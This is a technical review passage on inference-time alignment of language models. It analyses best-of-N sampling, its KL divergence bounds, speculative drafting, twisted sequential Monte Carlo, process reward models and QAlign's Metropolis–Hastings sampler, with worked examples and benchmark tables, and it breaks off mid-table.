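This has the form of a reward tilt, with log F(y) in place of the reward and 1/(N − 1) in place of β. Each additional draw strengthens the tilt, so best-of-N has no fixed target to converge to.

The same expression shows that for best-of-N to match the tilted target exactly, r(y)/β and (N − 1) log F(y) must differ only by a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for single-token outputs with distinct rewards, this is the only case of exact agreement. Rewards must have a maximum, and a random response's shortfall from it must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1). If the average shortfall is 1, best-of-5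 samples exactly from the target with β = 0.25, and best-of-101 from the target with β = 0.01. Exact agreement also requires a continuum of outputs, which no language model has. In a matching example with d equally likely tokens, the paper finds that the remaining divergence shrinks like 1/d².

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N that draws N from a Poisson distribution and closely approximates the target when rewards are uniformly distributed. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the Poisson mean is μ, the probability that no draw scores above u is exp(−μ(1 − u)). The winning reward therefore has a density proportional to exp(μu), which is the tilted target with β = 1/μ. The only discrepancy comes from the small chance, exp(−μ), of drawing no candidates. As with best-of-N, the match depends on a particular distribution of rewards, which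 real reward models may not produce.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-N, many papers took the divergence from a formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is exact in the limit of infinitely many possible responses. In that limit, F(y), the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than y, is uniformly distributed under the base model, and best-of-N multiplies the density by N F^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log F over the responses that best-of-N returns, and the average of log F is −1/N. In a real model, each response covers an interval of F values rather than a single point. Grouping outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise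 it, so the formula becomes an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues proved the bound and showed that earlier papers were wrong to treat it as an equality.

They illustrate the error with two equally likely responses, one with a higher reward. Best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69. The formula gives 1.40 at N = 10 and grows without limit as N increases. The bottom row of the table shows the same effect, with a bound of 5.91 and a true value of 4.61.

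The formula's accuracy depends on how likely the same response is to turn up more than once among the N draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With δ = 1/38,000, the probability of a 100-token response whose tokens each had probability 0.9, the error at N = 10 is below 0.005. If the best response has probability ε and Nε is well above 1, the error grows like log(Nε). Beirami and colleagues saw this with the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on prompts that have few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was already a loose upper bound at about 20 draws. They propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability of the returned response, which closely tracked the true divergence in their numerical tests.

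So the formula is most reliable for long, open-ended answers and least reliable for short factual ones. Since it can only overstate the divergence, published plots that rely on it make best-of-N look worse than it is.

The bound also limits how much extra draws can raise the average reward. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in average reward grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence if the base model's rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution or rarer. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2 KL), which is the tilted target's gain at the same KL. Going from 16 to 256 draws raises this limit only from 1.9σ to 3.0σ.

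### When best-of-N is nearly optimal

A method can miss the target for a given β and still achieve a high average reward for its KL divergence from the base model. The fair comparison is with the tilted distribution that has the same divergence, since it has the highest average reward possible at that divergence. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.523 and an average reward of 1.29, while the tilted distribution with the same divergence (β ≈ 1.10) has an average reward of 1.48. The base model's average reward is 0.52, so best-of-4 achieves 80% of the improvement possible at that divergence.

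Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a method stays within the same divergence budget and its average reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal tilted distribution is at most ε/β. For best-of-4, this bound is 0.19/1.10 ≈ 0.17. When the tilt is strong, β is small, so even a minor reward gap allows a considerable difference between the distributions.

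For their main result, they assume that the model draws each of m tokens independently from one distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If N = exp(mδ), the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimal tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as the response length m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, with a reward that is a sum over adjacent contexts.

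The result has limited bearing on practice. It concerns divergence per token, so the total can still grow with length, though more slowly than the length itself. It also requires N to grow exponentially with length. A modest budget of δ = 0.1 per token takes about 22,000 draws for a 100-token response and more than 10⁴³ for 1,000 tokens. With 64 draws and 500 tokens, the budget is about 0.008 per token, so even without the result, both distributions are close per token to the base model and therefore to each other.

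Numerical checks on small problems are more encouraging. With random base probabilities and rewards on more than 1,000 outcomes, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-N stayed within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the optimum for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, the divergence could be larger but stayed below 0.5. The first result may be partly due to how the random rewards are generated. In their setup the reward is the logarithm of a probability, and the logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the exponential distribution that makes best-of-N and the tilted target agree. Rewards from a trained reward model may be distributed quite differently. Verdun and colleagues give a three-outcome example in which best-of-N stays visibly below the optimal curve until N reaches about 50, while soft best-of-N can follow the curve closely with a suitable β.

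Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-N performs better than rewind-and-repeat for a given divergence but worse for a given amount of computation. In the example, rewind-and-repeat with a threshold of 2 uses 10 draws on average and never returns A or B, whereas best-of-10 returns B 34% of the time. All of this assumes that the reward model is right. If it is faulty, increasing N can lower the true reward.

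Length is a problem for every method that chooses among complete responses. Suppose a response has ten independent parts, each with the four options of the example, and its total reward is the sum of the parts' rewards. Rejection sampling of whole responses would need 20.8¹⁰ draws, or about 15 trillion. Applying rejection sampling to each part separately would give exactly the same distribution with about 208 draws of single parts. Verdun and colleagues analyse a similar model and find that best-of-N also becomes inefficient when it selects long blocks instead of single symbols. They stress that real text doesn't split up so neatly, but the comparison is a strong reason to apply the reward before a response is complete.

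### Drafting with a smaller model

The other way to cut costs is to make each draw cheaper. Importance weights don't require the draws to come from the base model, so long as the weights correct for where they did come from. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use this to let a small model write the candidates. Call the small model's distribution πS. Multiplying and dividing the target by πS gives

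π*(y) ∝ πS(y) × [π0(y)/πS(y)] × exp(r(y)/β)

This is a reward tilt of the small model, with an adjusted reward:

r̃(y) = r(y) + β log(π0(y)/πS(y))

Soft best-of-N on drafts from πS, with r̃ in place of r, therefore converges to the tilted version of the large model. The large model still has to compute π0(y) for each draft, but it can do this in one parallel pass over the tokens, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

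A poor draft model raises the number of candidates needed. Suppose πS gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.045 and 0.005. It produces D half as often as the base model, so the likelihood ratio doubles D's weight. The average of π*/πS under the target is 10.5, compared with 5.4 for draws from the base model. Drafting then saves compute only if each candidate, including the scoring pass, takes less than about half as much compute as a candidate from the base model.

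Geuter and colleagues bound the error by applying the result for soft best-of-N to the new weights. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the divergence KL(π*‖output) is at most ε when

N ≥ [(χ²(π0‖πS) + 1) exp(2R/β) − 1] / (exp(ε) − 1)

The term χ²(π0‖πS) + 1 is the average of π0/πS under π0 and measures how well the small model covers the large one. The exponential accounts for the reward's worst-case effect. In the experiments, R is 1 and β is 0.05, which makes the exponential about 2 × 10¹⁷, while N never exceeds 256. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges as N grows, but it gives no useful guarantee at the settings tested.

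The full algorithm also departs from the derivation in two ways. First, it works on one reasoning step at a time, ending each step at a blank line and scoring the partial solution with a process reward model. Tilting each step by its own reward and normalising each time does not in general give the tilted distribution over whole responses. Second, if the chosen draft's adjusted reward is below 0.5, the algorithm discards the draft and runs soft best-of-N on new steps from the large model. The bound doesn't cover this fallback, which the authors added because it improved accuracy.

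The experiments with Guided Speculative Inference used five benchmarks: four sets of mathematics and other quantitative problems (MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and GSM8K) and the science and mathematics questions from MMLU. All the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one set of experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion one, and in the other, a 1.7-billion model drafted for a 14-billion one. Guided Speculative Inference was more accurate than both soft best-of-N with the small model alone and reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method that accepts a draft step if its reward is high enough and ignores the likelihood ratio. In some settings it also beat soft best-of-N with the large model.

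The algorithm kept between 77% and 92% of the draft steps. With the larger pair and 16 candidates per step, it generated 0.83 steps per second, compared with 0.55 for soft best-of-N with the large model, and was about 3% less accurate in relative terms. Its solutions took slightly more steps, so total time fell by less than time per step did, at most 28%. Running the 7-billion-parameter process reward model took up a significant part of the remaining time.

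Accuracy does not measure how close the output is to the target, so beating the large model's own soft best-of-N does not show closeness. The version without the fallback is more informative because it is the version the theorem describes, for a single step. It was clearly less accurate at small N, but it gained the most from additional candidates and was the only method still improving at around 256 candidates. We would expect this if the small model rarely generates some of the steps that the target favours. The likelihood ratio can also fail. In one MATH500 solution, the algorithm rejected correct steps because the large model would have worded them very differently.

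## How can the reward guide a response while it is being written?

A reward model scores finished responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Using the reward during writing therefore requires forecasting how an unfinished response will turn out. One such forecast, the optimal twist, would give exact samples from the target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) set out its theory for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Nobody can compute the optimal twist for a real model, so practical methods estimate it, and some also correct for errors in the estimate.

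### The optimal twist

Let s be a prefix, meaning the part of a response written so far. The target's probability of starting with s is the sum of π* over all responses that begin with s:

π*(s) = π0(s) × Σ π0(rest | s) exp(r(s, rest)/β) / Z = π0(s) ψ*(s) / Z

The optimal twist ψ*(s) = E[exp(r/β) | s] is the average exponentiated reward when the base model completes s. Dividing the formula for a prefix with one more token by the formula for s gives the target's next-token probabilities:

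π*(token | s) = π0(token | s) × ψ*(s, token) / ψ*(s)

In the four-response example with β = 1, the base model follows u with A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, so ψ*(u) = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 2.72 = 1.573. It follows v with C 90% of the time and D 10%, so ψ*(v) = 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 54.60 = 12.11. The probability of starting with v rises from 0.10 to 0.10 × 12.11 / 2.626 = 0.461. After v, the rule gives D a probability of 0.10 × 54.60 / 12.11 = 0.451. The product of these two probabilities is 0.208, which is D's probability under the target.

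The twist of a prefix is also the average of the twists one token later:

ψ*(s) = Σ π0(token | s) ψ*(s, token)

This recursion starts from complete responses, where ψ* is exp(r/β), and works backwards to the empty prefix. The twist there is the partition function Z, which here is 0.9 × 1.573 + 0.1 × 12.11 = 2.626, so computing the optimal twist exactly is at least as hard as computing Z. However, a prefix's twist is an average over completions, so one can estimate it from samples or train a network to predict it.

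### Why the average reward is the wrong score

Predicting a prefix's average reward and exponentiating it can underestimate ψ*, because the average of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the average. The gap grows with the spread of the rewards. The average rewards after u and v are 0.333 and 2.2, whose exponentials are 1.40 and 9.03. Using these in place of ψ* gives v a probability of 0.418 instead of 0.461.

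Weighting each token by the exponential of its average future reward can give probabilities far from the target. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with a safe token or a risky one. Every completion of the safe token has a reward of 2. After the risky token, 10% of completions have a reward of 4 and the rest have a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, exponentiating the average rewards gives the risky token a probability of 3.9%, while the target, which averages the exponentiated rewards, gives it 85%.

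The average reward is so far off because it is calculated over the base model's completions. Under the target, the reward also influences the later tokens, and 99.7% of responses that start with the risky token receive a reward of 4.

Reinforcement learning has a name for the right quantity. The soft value of a prefix is

V(s) = β log ψ*(s)

Taking logarithms of the recursion gives V(s) = β log Σ π0(token | s) exp(V(s, token)/β), which Zhao and colleagues identify with the soft Bellman equation. Their formulas look different because they put β in the numerator. As β grows, V(s) approaches the average reward under the base model. As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the highest reward any completion can reach.

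The soft value is also the highest penalised reward a model can get from s onwards, by the same identity that made β log Z the maximum of the RLHF objective. After v, the target's completions have an average reward of 2.90 and a KL divergence of 0.41 from the base model's. The difference is 2.49, which equals the soft value, log 12.11.

### Reweighting one token at a time

Researchers were multiplying next-token probabilities by a prediction about the complete text before they called such a prediction a twist. Yang and Klein (2021) introduced *FUDGE* ("future discriminators for generation"), which trains a classifier on unfinished text to predict whether the complete text will have some attribute, such as a formal tone. At each step, FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's prediction for the text so far plus that token.

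With a perfect classifier, this rule samples exactly from the base model conditioned on the attribute. Suppose the attribute is approval by the imaginary judge from the Bayesian derivation. The judge approves 2.9% of completions after u and 22.2% after v. The ratio of these probabilities is 7.7, the same as the ratio of the twists, and only this ratio affects the choice between u and v.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to general rewards in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They train a network, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward of base-model completions, then multiply each token's probability by exp(prediction/β). In the four-response example, a perfect prefix scorer would give the figure of 0.418. They prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that weighs the average reward against the KL divergence of the next token alone. As they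 acknowledge, that objective is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-response objective, so the rule does not in general sample from the tilted target.

Their paper compares two ways to train the prefix scorer:

- CD-FUDGE lets the base model finish a response and trains the scorer to predict its final reward from every prefix. Each reward is a noisy reading, but with squared-error loss the best prediction is the average.
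- CD-Q uses the fact that a prefix's average reward equals the average of its successors' average rewards. It trains the scorer to agree with its own predictions one token later, and only complete responses need an actual reward. The training responses don't have to come from the base model.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) also trains a network, a version of GPT-2 small, to predict the final reward from every prefix. Its main contribution is speed. The network processes text only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its earlier computations, which can be reused. The method scores only a limited number of candidate tokens at each step, since a vocabulary may contain tens of thousands.

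Even so, a separate scorer adds computation for every token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that generating with a learned twist requires a pass through the twist network as well as the base model. Mudgal and colleagues also test a blockwise version, which repeatedly draws K continuations of M tokens and keeps the one with the highest prefix score. In their experiments, this version matched the reward of ordinary best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. Like best-of-K, it selects the highest-scoring candidate instead of sampling from the target distribution.

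Token-level reweighting cannot correct a scorer's bad forecast. If the scorer undervalues a prefix, too few of the sampled responses start with it, however many one draws. Sequential Monte Carlo removes this limitation by tracking how each response was generated.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It needs a twist function ψ, which may be only a rough estimate of ψ*, and a proposal q, the distribution from which it draws the next token. The proposal can be the base model itself. Starting from K empty responses, the algorithm repeats three steps:

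1. **Propose.** Draw a next token from q for every particle.
2. **Weight.** Give each particle the weight

   w = [π0(token | s) / q(token | s)] × ψ(s, token) / ψ(s)

For the token that completes the response, exp(r/β) replaces ψ(s, token).
3. **Resample.** Draw K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This tends to duplicate particles with high weights and drop those with low weights.

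Each complete response in the final set keeps its last weight. To return a single answer, the method picks one response at random with probability proportional to its weight, as in soft best-of-N.

With K = 100, the base model as proposal and the optimal twist, about 90 particles in the example begin with u and 10 with v. Resampling changes this to about 54 and 46. Each particle then draws its second token from the base model and gets a final weight of exp(r)/ψ*(prefix):

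| Response | Expected particles | Final weight | Particles × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.9 | 0.64 | 22.8 |
| B | 18.0 | 1.73 | 31.0 |
| C | 41.5 | 0.61 | 25.3 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.51 | 20.8 |

The last column gives the target's percentages. Fewer than 2% of such batches have no D, compared with 37% for importance sampling with 100 complete responses. The percentage is lower with SMC because it copies responses that start with v before drawing their second tokens.

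The final weights correct for a poor twist because each twist value enters the calculation twice. A high ψ(s) gives a prefix extra copies when the algorithm resamples, and the next weight then divides by the same ψ(s). The intermediate twists therefore cancel in the product of all of a response's weights, leaving the ordinary importance weight, π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y).

Suppose we swap the two twists, so that ψ(u) = 12.11 and ψ(v) = 1.573. After resampling, only about 1.4 out of 100 particles start with v. Their final weights are large enough that the expected totals still have the target's proportions, but a D turns up only about once in 700 particles, so a batch of 100 is usually far off. Poor twists raise the number of particles needed but do not change the distribution that SMC approaches as that number grows. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves error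 bounds for a finite number of particles and a limit that applies to every method of this type.

Any token-level rule can also serve as the proposal. If q is the average-reward rule from Controlled Decoding, responses that start with v get a relative weight of 1.10 and the others 0.93. These weights are even enough to give an effective sample size of 99%, so the correction loses little efficiency here. When q is proportional to π0 × ψ, a particle's weight doesn't depend on the token it has just drawn, except at the last step. Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal and show that it minimises the variance of the next weight. In their tests, it needed far fewer particles than using the base model as the proposal, and resampling made little difference once it was used.

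Even crude, hand-written twists can be useful. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) steer chatbots towards constructions that a learner is studying, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" form. Short programs check unfinished sentences for cues such as the word "enjoy", and a stricter program parses the finished sentence. With detailed prompts, the model Qwen 2 0.5B used the required construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight.

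McCurdy and colleagues also compare SMC with an earlier study that used FUDGE on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with up to six constructions required at once. FUDGE produced 69% of the required constructions on average. SMC produced 68% with four particles, 72% with eight and 78% with 32. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling, because FUDGE used trained classifiers and SMC used programs written by a large language model, with some manual repairs. McCurdy and colleagues return the highest-weighted particle instead of drawing one at random, so their experiments test how well SMC meets a constraint more than how well it samples.

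### Learning twists by contrast

For most rewards nobody can write such a program, so developers have to train the twist. Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning. A twist network ψθ defines a distribution over prefixes of each length, proportional to π0(s) ψθ(s), and training brings it closer to the target's distribution over prefixes of that length. The loss is the sum, over all lengths t, of the forward KL divergences:

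Σ KL(π*(s_t) ‖ πθ(s_t))

The gradient of each term is a difference between two averages, and training moves the network in the direction

E_π*[∇ log ψθ(s)] − E_πθ[∇ log ψθ(s)]

Each update raises the twist on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the network's current distribution. Suppose training begins with ψθ = 1 for both u and v. Responses from the target start with v 46% of the time, but those from the current distribution do so only 10% of the time, so training raises ψθ(v) relative to ψθ(u). The updates stop when ψθ(v) is 7.7 times ψθ(u), because the two distributions then agree.

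Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because it penalises failing to cover responses that the target produces. If a twist is much too low for a good prefix, SMC will probably drop every copy of that prefix, and later steps cannot recover it.

Prefixes from the target are hard to obtain because the target is the distribution one is trying to sample from. Rejection sampling is sometimes practical during training, and each accepted response can then be cut off at any length to give a correct prefix. For filling in missing text, the base model can write a full passage. Its ending then serves as the condition, and its beginning is an exact sample given that ending. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues run SMC with the current twists and weight the finished responses by their true exponentiated rewards. This worked even for toxic stories so rare under the base model that exact rejection sampling could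 take hundreds of thousands of draws.

Other losses can be used to learn the same function. One, from reinforcement learning, penalises violations of the recursion. Another, SIXO, trains a classifier to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's. Later work has kept the contrastive approach. For example, *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) starts from the loss of Zhao and colleagues.

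A twist can predict rewards well overall and still be useless for resampling, which only compares particles that answer the same prompt. In *LatticeSMC* (2026), a learned twist explained 90% of the variation in future reward across prompts, but its correlation with future reward among particles for the same prompt was −0.04.

### Process reward models as ready-made twists

For mathematics, developers often already have a process reward model, a network that scores an unfinished solution by estimating whether the reasoning so far is sound. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats such models as practical substitutes for the optimal twist.

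*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model to guide sampling. It treats each step of a solution as either accepted or rejected, with the reward model giving the probability of acceptance, and samples solutions conditional on every step being accepted. Its algorithm, particle filtering, is sequential Monte Carlo with the base model as the proposal. The base model extends each particle, a partial solution, by one reasoning step. The reward model then scores the particles, and the algorithm resamples them with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores.

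This differs from twisted SMC because the weights are never divided by the previous score. A lead of 0.4 in the score, held for ten steps, multiplies a solution's odds by e⁴ ≈ 55. If exp(score) were a twist, the intermediate scores would cancel and the same lead would multiply the odds by only e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The algorithm therefore favours solutions that score well throughout, and its target is not the base model tilted by a final reward. It also samples tokens at a temperature of 0.8, which gives even more probability to the base model's most likely tokens.

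The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward model and a budget of 64 solutions per problem. The main comparison was with DVTS, which runs several beam searches in parallel. Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, whereas particle filtering gives the others a chance too. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was as follows:

| Model writing the solutions | One greedy answer | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
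|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times fewer solutions than DVTS to reach the same accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, DVTS needed 128 solutions to match particle filtering with 8. The advantage is much smaller for the two mathematics models. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 harder problems, it was one or two problems for every model. Counting solutions also leaves out the reward model's computation, and the reward model is seven times the size of the smallest model it guides.

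Puri and colleagues argue that sampling tolerates errors in the reward model better than search does, because it doesn't rely entirely on the top-scoring candidates. The results fit this explanation but do not test it directly. The experiments compare process reward models of varying quality only with particle filtering, so they don't show whether a worse reward model harms search more than sampling.

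Particle filtering can still settle on a few partial responses too early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that overconfident early scores leave the particles too similar, and that the scores reflect the quality of the current step more than its long-term potential. The paper's remedies keep the particles more varied and add a form of lookahead. On AIME 2025 problems with Qwen3-1.7B, they improved on standard particle filtering for every number of particles tested.

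### Estimating the twist by finishing the response

Instead of training a twist, one can have the base model complete a prefix several times and average the exponentiated rewards. This estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. After v in the example, two completions both miss D 81% of the time, and the estimate is 7.39 instead of the true value, 12.11.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of lookahead in a training-free method. Its target multiplies the base model's probabilities by reward scores for the prefixes, and the experiments also raise the base model's probabilities to the fourth power to sharpen them. The method extends sixteen particles in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science questions or 64 for code. It weights them by the reward alone and resamples when the effective sample size is too low.

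The method looks ahead only after resampling. If copying has produced duplicates with low rewards, a Markov chain Monte Carlo step proposes a replacement for a duplicate's latest block. The method generates two continuations of each version to estimate how well it will turn out, then accepts the replacement with a probability that depends on the comparison. The resampling stage sharpens each next-token distribution separately, but the replacement stage sharpens the distribution over whole responses. Because these targets differ, the guarantees for either stage alone don't cover the combined method.

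The results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, HumanEval (programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| SMC without lookahead | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| Full method | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, applied here to mathematics problems, so its low HumanEval score is not a fair measure of what training can achieve on code. The sampler also had an advantage on code, because its reward came from running unit tests similar to those HumanEval uses to grade answers. On mathematics, where neither objection applies, the full method clearly beat GRPO for two of the three models tested and was about level with it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (78.2% against 78.5%).

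The most informative comparison is with SMC without lookahead, which uses the same rewards and number of particles. The full method did better on every benchmark with all three models, by 2.6 to 15.3 percentage points. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit lookahead, but the version without it also lacks the replacement step and the extra computation that goes with that step. A separate test on 82 HumanEval tasks suggests that adding particles alone would not make up the difference. SMC without lookahead levelled off at 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

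### Rejection sampling at every step

SMC needs several particles at a time because it compares them with one another. Rejection sampling can use the same twists to generate a single response. At each step, it draws a token from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(V(s, token) − R), where V is the soft value, β is 1 and R is an upper bound on V. If it rejects the token, it draws another for the same position.

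A single cap for all steps wastes many draws, because early prefixes rarely have soft values close to the highest possible reward. With R = 4 at every step, the four-response example takes an average of 41.6 token draws per response, the same as rejecting whole two-token responses. If the cap at each step is instead the highest soft value available there (2.49 for the first token, 1 after u and 4 after v), the samples are still exact, but the average falls to 7.6 token draws.

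Finding the highest soft value at every step is impractical with a large vocabulary. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a function to predict a suitable cap from the current state. They use the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a random quantity takes extreme values, to set the cap so that the next soft value exceeds it with probability at most δ. A larger δ allows lower caps and fewer draws, but the very best continuations are then accepted less often than the target requires. They prove a bound on this error and a separate one for errors in the estimated soft values.

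Their language-model experiments use LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The mathematics carries over, with a partly masked response taking the place of the prefix. The first test asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. Compute is relative to one unguided response, and the guided methods in this table used δ = 0.5 where it applies:

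| Method | Average reward | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise rejection, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
| Learned caps, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Stepwise rejection, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned caps, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The learned caps gave about the same rewards as stepwise rejection with a single cap, and at β = 0.1 they needed an eighth of the compute. They also gave rewards close to those of best-of-2 with 20 to 40% less compute.

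In a second test, LLaDA completed polite refusals, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored them. After training on 410 prompts, the method got higher rewards than best-of-N with the same compute on 102 new prompts. These tasks are short and narrow, and the compute figures leave out the compute used to train the soft-value model. Madhow and colleagues' theory also covers models that write from left to right, but they didn't test one. Because the error bound adds up over steps, a response of several thousand tokens would be a much harder test.

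## Can repeated revision turn a response into a sample from the target?

Whereas sequential Monte Carlo grows many partial responses and chooses among them, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly revises one complete response. Each step proposes a change, then applies a random rule to decide whether to keep it. With a suitable rule, the probability of finding a given response after many steps approaches its probability under the target π*, whatever the starting response was. The sequence of responses is a Markov chain because each response depends only on the one before it.

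### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The standard rule dates from 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Let q(y′|y) be the probability of proposing y′ when the current response is y. The method accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [π*(y′) q(y|y′)] / [π*(y) q(y′|y)])

If it rejects the proposal, the current response stays and counts again as the next entry in the chain.

The rule uses only the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, so Z cancels and the method needs only those responses' base probabilities and rewards.

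If the current responses of a large number of chains already follow π*, the rule makes about as many chains move from y to y′ as from y′ to y, for every pair, so the overall proportions stay the same. Chains that start elsewhere will approach these proportions as long as the proposals can eventually reach every response and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

### QAlign

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, apply this rule to the reward-tilted target. Their method, QAlign, takes its way of proposing changes from QUEST, an earlier method that sampled translations according to a quality score. Each step works as follows:

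1. Pick a cut point uniformly at random among the tokens of the current response.
2. Keep everything before the cut and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new response with the reward model.
4. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(Δr/β) × old length / new length), where Δr is the new reward minus the old one.

The general rule contains several token probabilities, but they cancel in this formula. The two responses share the text before the cut, so the ratio of their base probabilities is π0(new ending)/π0(old ending), each given the shared text. The base model also writes the proposals, so the ratio of the backward to the forward proposal probability is π0(old ending)/π0(new ending), which cancels the first ratio. The length ratio comes from the choice of cut point. If a rewrite lengthens a response from 100 to 200 tokens, the probability of choosing the same cut for the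 return move is 1/200 instead of 1/100. The return move is therefore half as likely, and QAlign accepts the rewrite only half the time when the rewards are equal.

The method therefore only needs the base model to continue a given text. Faria and Smith point out that it could run on a closed model through an API, though they tested only open-weight ones. The cancellation holds only if the base model generates the endings. With any other proposal, QAlign would need token probabilities from both models.

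In the four-response example with β = 1, every response has two tokens, so the length ratio is always 1. QAlign always accepts a proposed move from A to D, because the reward rises by 4. It accepts the reverse move with probability exp(−4), or 1.8%. Half of the cuts fall before the first token, so the base model proposes D from A on 0.5% of steps and A from D on 30%. When the current response is distributed according to the target, the probability that a step moves from A to D is 0.228 × 0.005 = 0.00114, and the probability that it moves from D to A is 0.208 × 0.30 × 0.0183, which is also 0.00114.

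Once the chain reaches D, it stays there for an average of 12.5 steps. These repeats give D its weight. Counting only the accepted moves would put D in 7% of the entries instead of 21%.

If the chain starts with a draw from the base model, its probability of being at D is 1%. This rises to 10% after 10 steps, 18% after 30 and 20.3% after 50, compared with 20.8% under the target. Thirty steps rewrite about 45 tokens, slightly more than the 42 that rejection sampling generates on average to produce one exact sample. QAlign doesn't save computation in a case this small, but unlike rejection sampling, it doesn't require an upper limit on the reward.

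### QAlign's results

QAlign uses the responses in the chain to choose its output, rather than returning the last one. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote over the responses' final answers. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response that shares the most wording, on average, with all the others. Its output is therefore a decision based on samples from (or near) the target, rather than a sample itself.

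In the main experiment, the base model was Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, the reward model was a general-purpose one from the same family, and β was 0.5. Faria and Smith compared QAlign with best-of-N, a plain majority vote over base-model responses, and a majority vote that weights each response by exp(r/β), which is self-normalised importance sampling. The last row of the table shows a majority vote over responses from another published version of Tülu 3 8B, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each method used 1,024 responses per question.

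| Model and method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Fine-tuned, weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
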